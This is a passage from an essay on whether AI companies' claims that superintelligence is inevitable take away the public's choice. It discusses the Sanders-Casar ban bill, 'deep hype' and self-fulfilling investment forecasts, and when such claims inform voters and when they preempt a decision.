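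Even so, the bill disproves the strongest version of the critics' claim, that officials never offered refusal as an option. Sanders had already introduced a bill in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because members of Congress introduce thousands of bills that never get a vote. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Few of them did in their advertisements, so most voters had little opportunity to choose between a candidate who would ban superintelligence and one who wouldn't.

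It's less clear that the inevitability claim is what holds the bill back, because some potential allies opposed it for other reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, would accept a pause of several years and a new agency, but he rejects a permanent ban by one country (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that others, including people in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. That objection is a version of the China-race claim, but supporters can answer it, for example by making the pause depend on China doing the same.

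Some people in the industry don't think superintelligence is inevitable. An OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer were among the employees who publicly supported the bill. The sponsors also quoted the companies' promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of AI it couldn't operate safely, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. A company that makes such a promise accepts that it could stop, even if it doubts its competitors would.

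### How a forecast can make itself true

Companies could also take the choice away by persuading investors, even if they never persuade the public. Scholars of the sociology of expectations study what predictions about technology lead people to do, as well as whether the predictions are accurate. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on two of these scholars, Harro van Lente and Jens Beckert. Beckert argues that people making economic decisions often can't calculate the odds that a new technology will succeed, so they rely on a plausible story about the future.

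With AI, the process starts when a company predicts AGI and investors give it money. The company uses the money to hire researchers and build data centres. More researchers join because the field seems to be heading that way, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. The models improve, which makes the prediction more believable and brings in more money. O'Sullivan adds that other kinds of AI research lose funding and staff. In his account, the forecast then comes true because it "commanded resources", and its accuracy has nothing to do with it.

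Ordinary hype about a product usually fades when the product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for promises so large, and with such uncertain dates, that it is hard to show they have failed. He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI, including what the term means, when AGI will arrive and how it will make money. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then a record for a private technology company, although researchers had not agreed on how to define what it was trying to build. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks deep hype makes resistance seem futile and closes off other economic models.

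A forecast can be accurate even if the outcome it predicts was avoidable. Suppose that heavy spending gives superintelligence a 70 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, that without it the chance is 10 per cent, and that investors will spend heavily only if they think the chance is above 40 per cent. Either forecast would then be right if investors believed it, because a forecast of 70 per cent would lead them to spend heavily and a forecast of 10 per cent would not. Similarly, if investors expected governments to enforce a ban, many would put their money elsewhere, and superintelligence would become less likely even before the ban took effect.

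Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that AGI isn't technically feasible, which is hard to maintain now that the models are so capable. Their progress makes his account of the process more worrying, but it also means investors no longer rely only on stories, because they can see what the models do and how much customers pay for them.

Expectations can speed up a technology that is within reach, but they can't make one possible, even with a lot of money behind them. The AI Now Institute gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Officials hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI, much as their successors fear China will. The programme failed even by its own standards.

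The investment raises the cost of refusing superintelligence. Once pension funds own shares in AI companies and towns depend on taxes from data centres, a ban would hurt many people who never wanted superintelligence. O'Sullivan calls the arrangement "heads-we-win, tails-you-lose", because investors keep the profits if AI succeeds while the public bears much of the cost if it doesn't. A legislature could still impose a ban and compensate some of the losers, but doing so would get harder every year.

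### What the companies could reply

The companies' simplest defence is that telling people about a real constraint helps them choose and doesn't take the decision away from them. If Chinese developers would continue whatever Americans did, voters need to know that before they support a ban that applies only to American companies. O'Sullivan writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". That may be a fair account of their motives, but it doesn't show that progress can be stopped.

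They could also say that persuasion is a normal part of politics. Campaigners of every kind say their side is winning, partly to attract supporters. Sanders calls AI executives "oligarchs" and wants voters to be alarmed, and O'Sullivan is trying to persuade his readers too. The companies have far more money than most of their opponents, which is a good reason to have disclosure rules and make sure opponents are heard, but it doesn't make the companies' arguments illegitimate.

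Some people who warn of catastrophe also speak as if superintelligence were certain to arrive. A prediction that it will arrive in three years and probably kill us leaves the public as little room to refuse it as an executive's promise of cures by the same date. People who gain nothing from the inevitability claim also believe it, which suggests that profit alone doesn't explain it.

O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute go further and blame such warnings for helping the industry. The institute argues that the warnings make AI seem all-powerful, encourage a race with China and increase interest in the systems they criticise. O'Sullivan argues that if extinction is at stake, democratic debate starts to look like a luxury. Some warnings probably have these effects. But fear of catastrophe also led people to write the Statement on Superintelligence and the Sanders bill, the two most prominent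 American proposals for refusing superintelligence. People can warn about what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence without claiming that someone will build it.

### When a claim informs a choice and when it preempts one

A landlord who tells his tenants that their building will come down whatever they do may be telling the truth. If the council has condemned the building, his warning helps them, because they can start looking for somewhere else to live. It is different if he has no evidence, or if he knows that repairs would save the building and doesn't mention them. It is different again if he hired the demolition crew himself and could still call it off.

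AI companies' claims vary in much the same way. In his essays, Amodei gives reasons that readers can check, while the slogan "beat China" comes with none. Even a wrong argument can help people choose, because they can see what they would have to disprove.

A claim can also mislead by leaving out a workable option. In its 2023 post, OpenAI presented a choice between something like global surveillance and building superintelligence carefully. Governments could instead monitor the relatively few sites able to train the most advanced models. Training has since become cheaper, which makes this harder, but the public should still hear about the option and its weaknesses.

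The speaker's own conduct matters most when the claim is about what developers will do. OpenAI gave the rapidly growing number of developers as one reason superintelligence would be hard to stop, while it was itself a leading developer. One way to judge such a claim is to ask how much would change if the speaker stopped. A small company can truthfully say that others would carry on without it, but when the heads of the leading companies together say that nobody can stop, they are partly describing their own plans.

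A company can avoid this problem by saying what it would do under a law that also bound its competitors. If it would obey such a law and wouldn't lobby against one, it can warn the public that it would be useless for one company to stop alone, and still leave them the choice of stopping every company. But if it spends money to prevent such a law, it is helping to create the situation it warns about.
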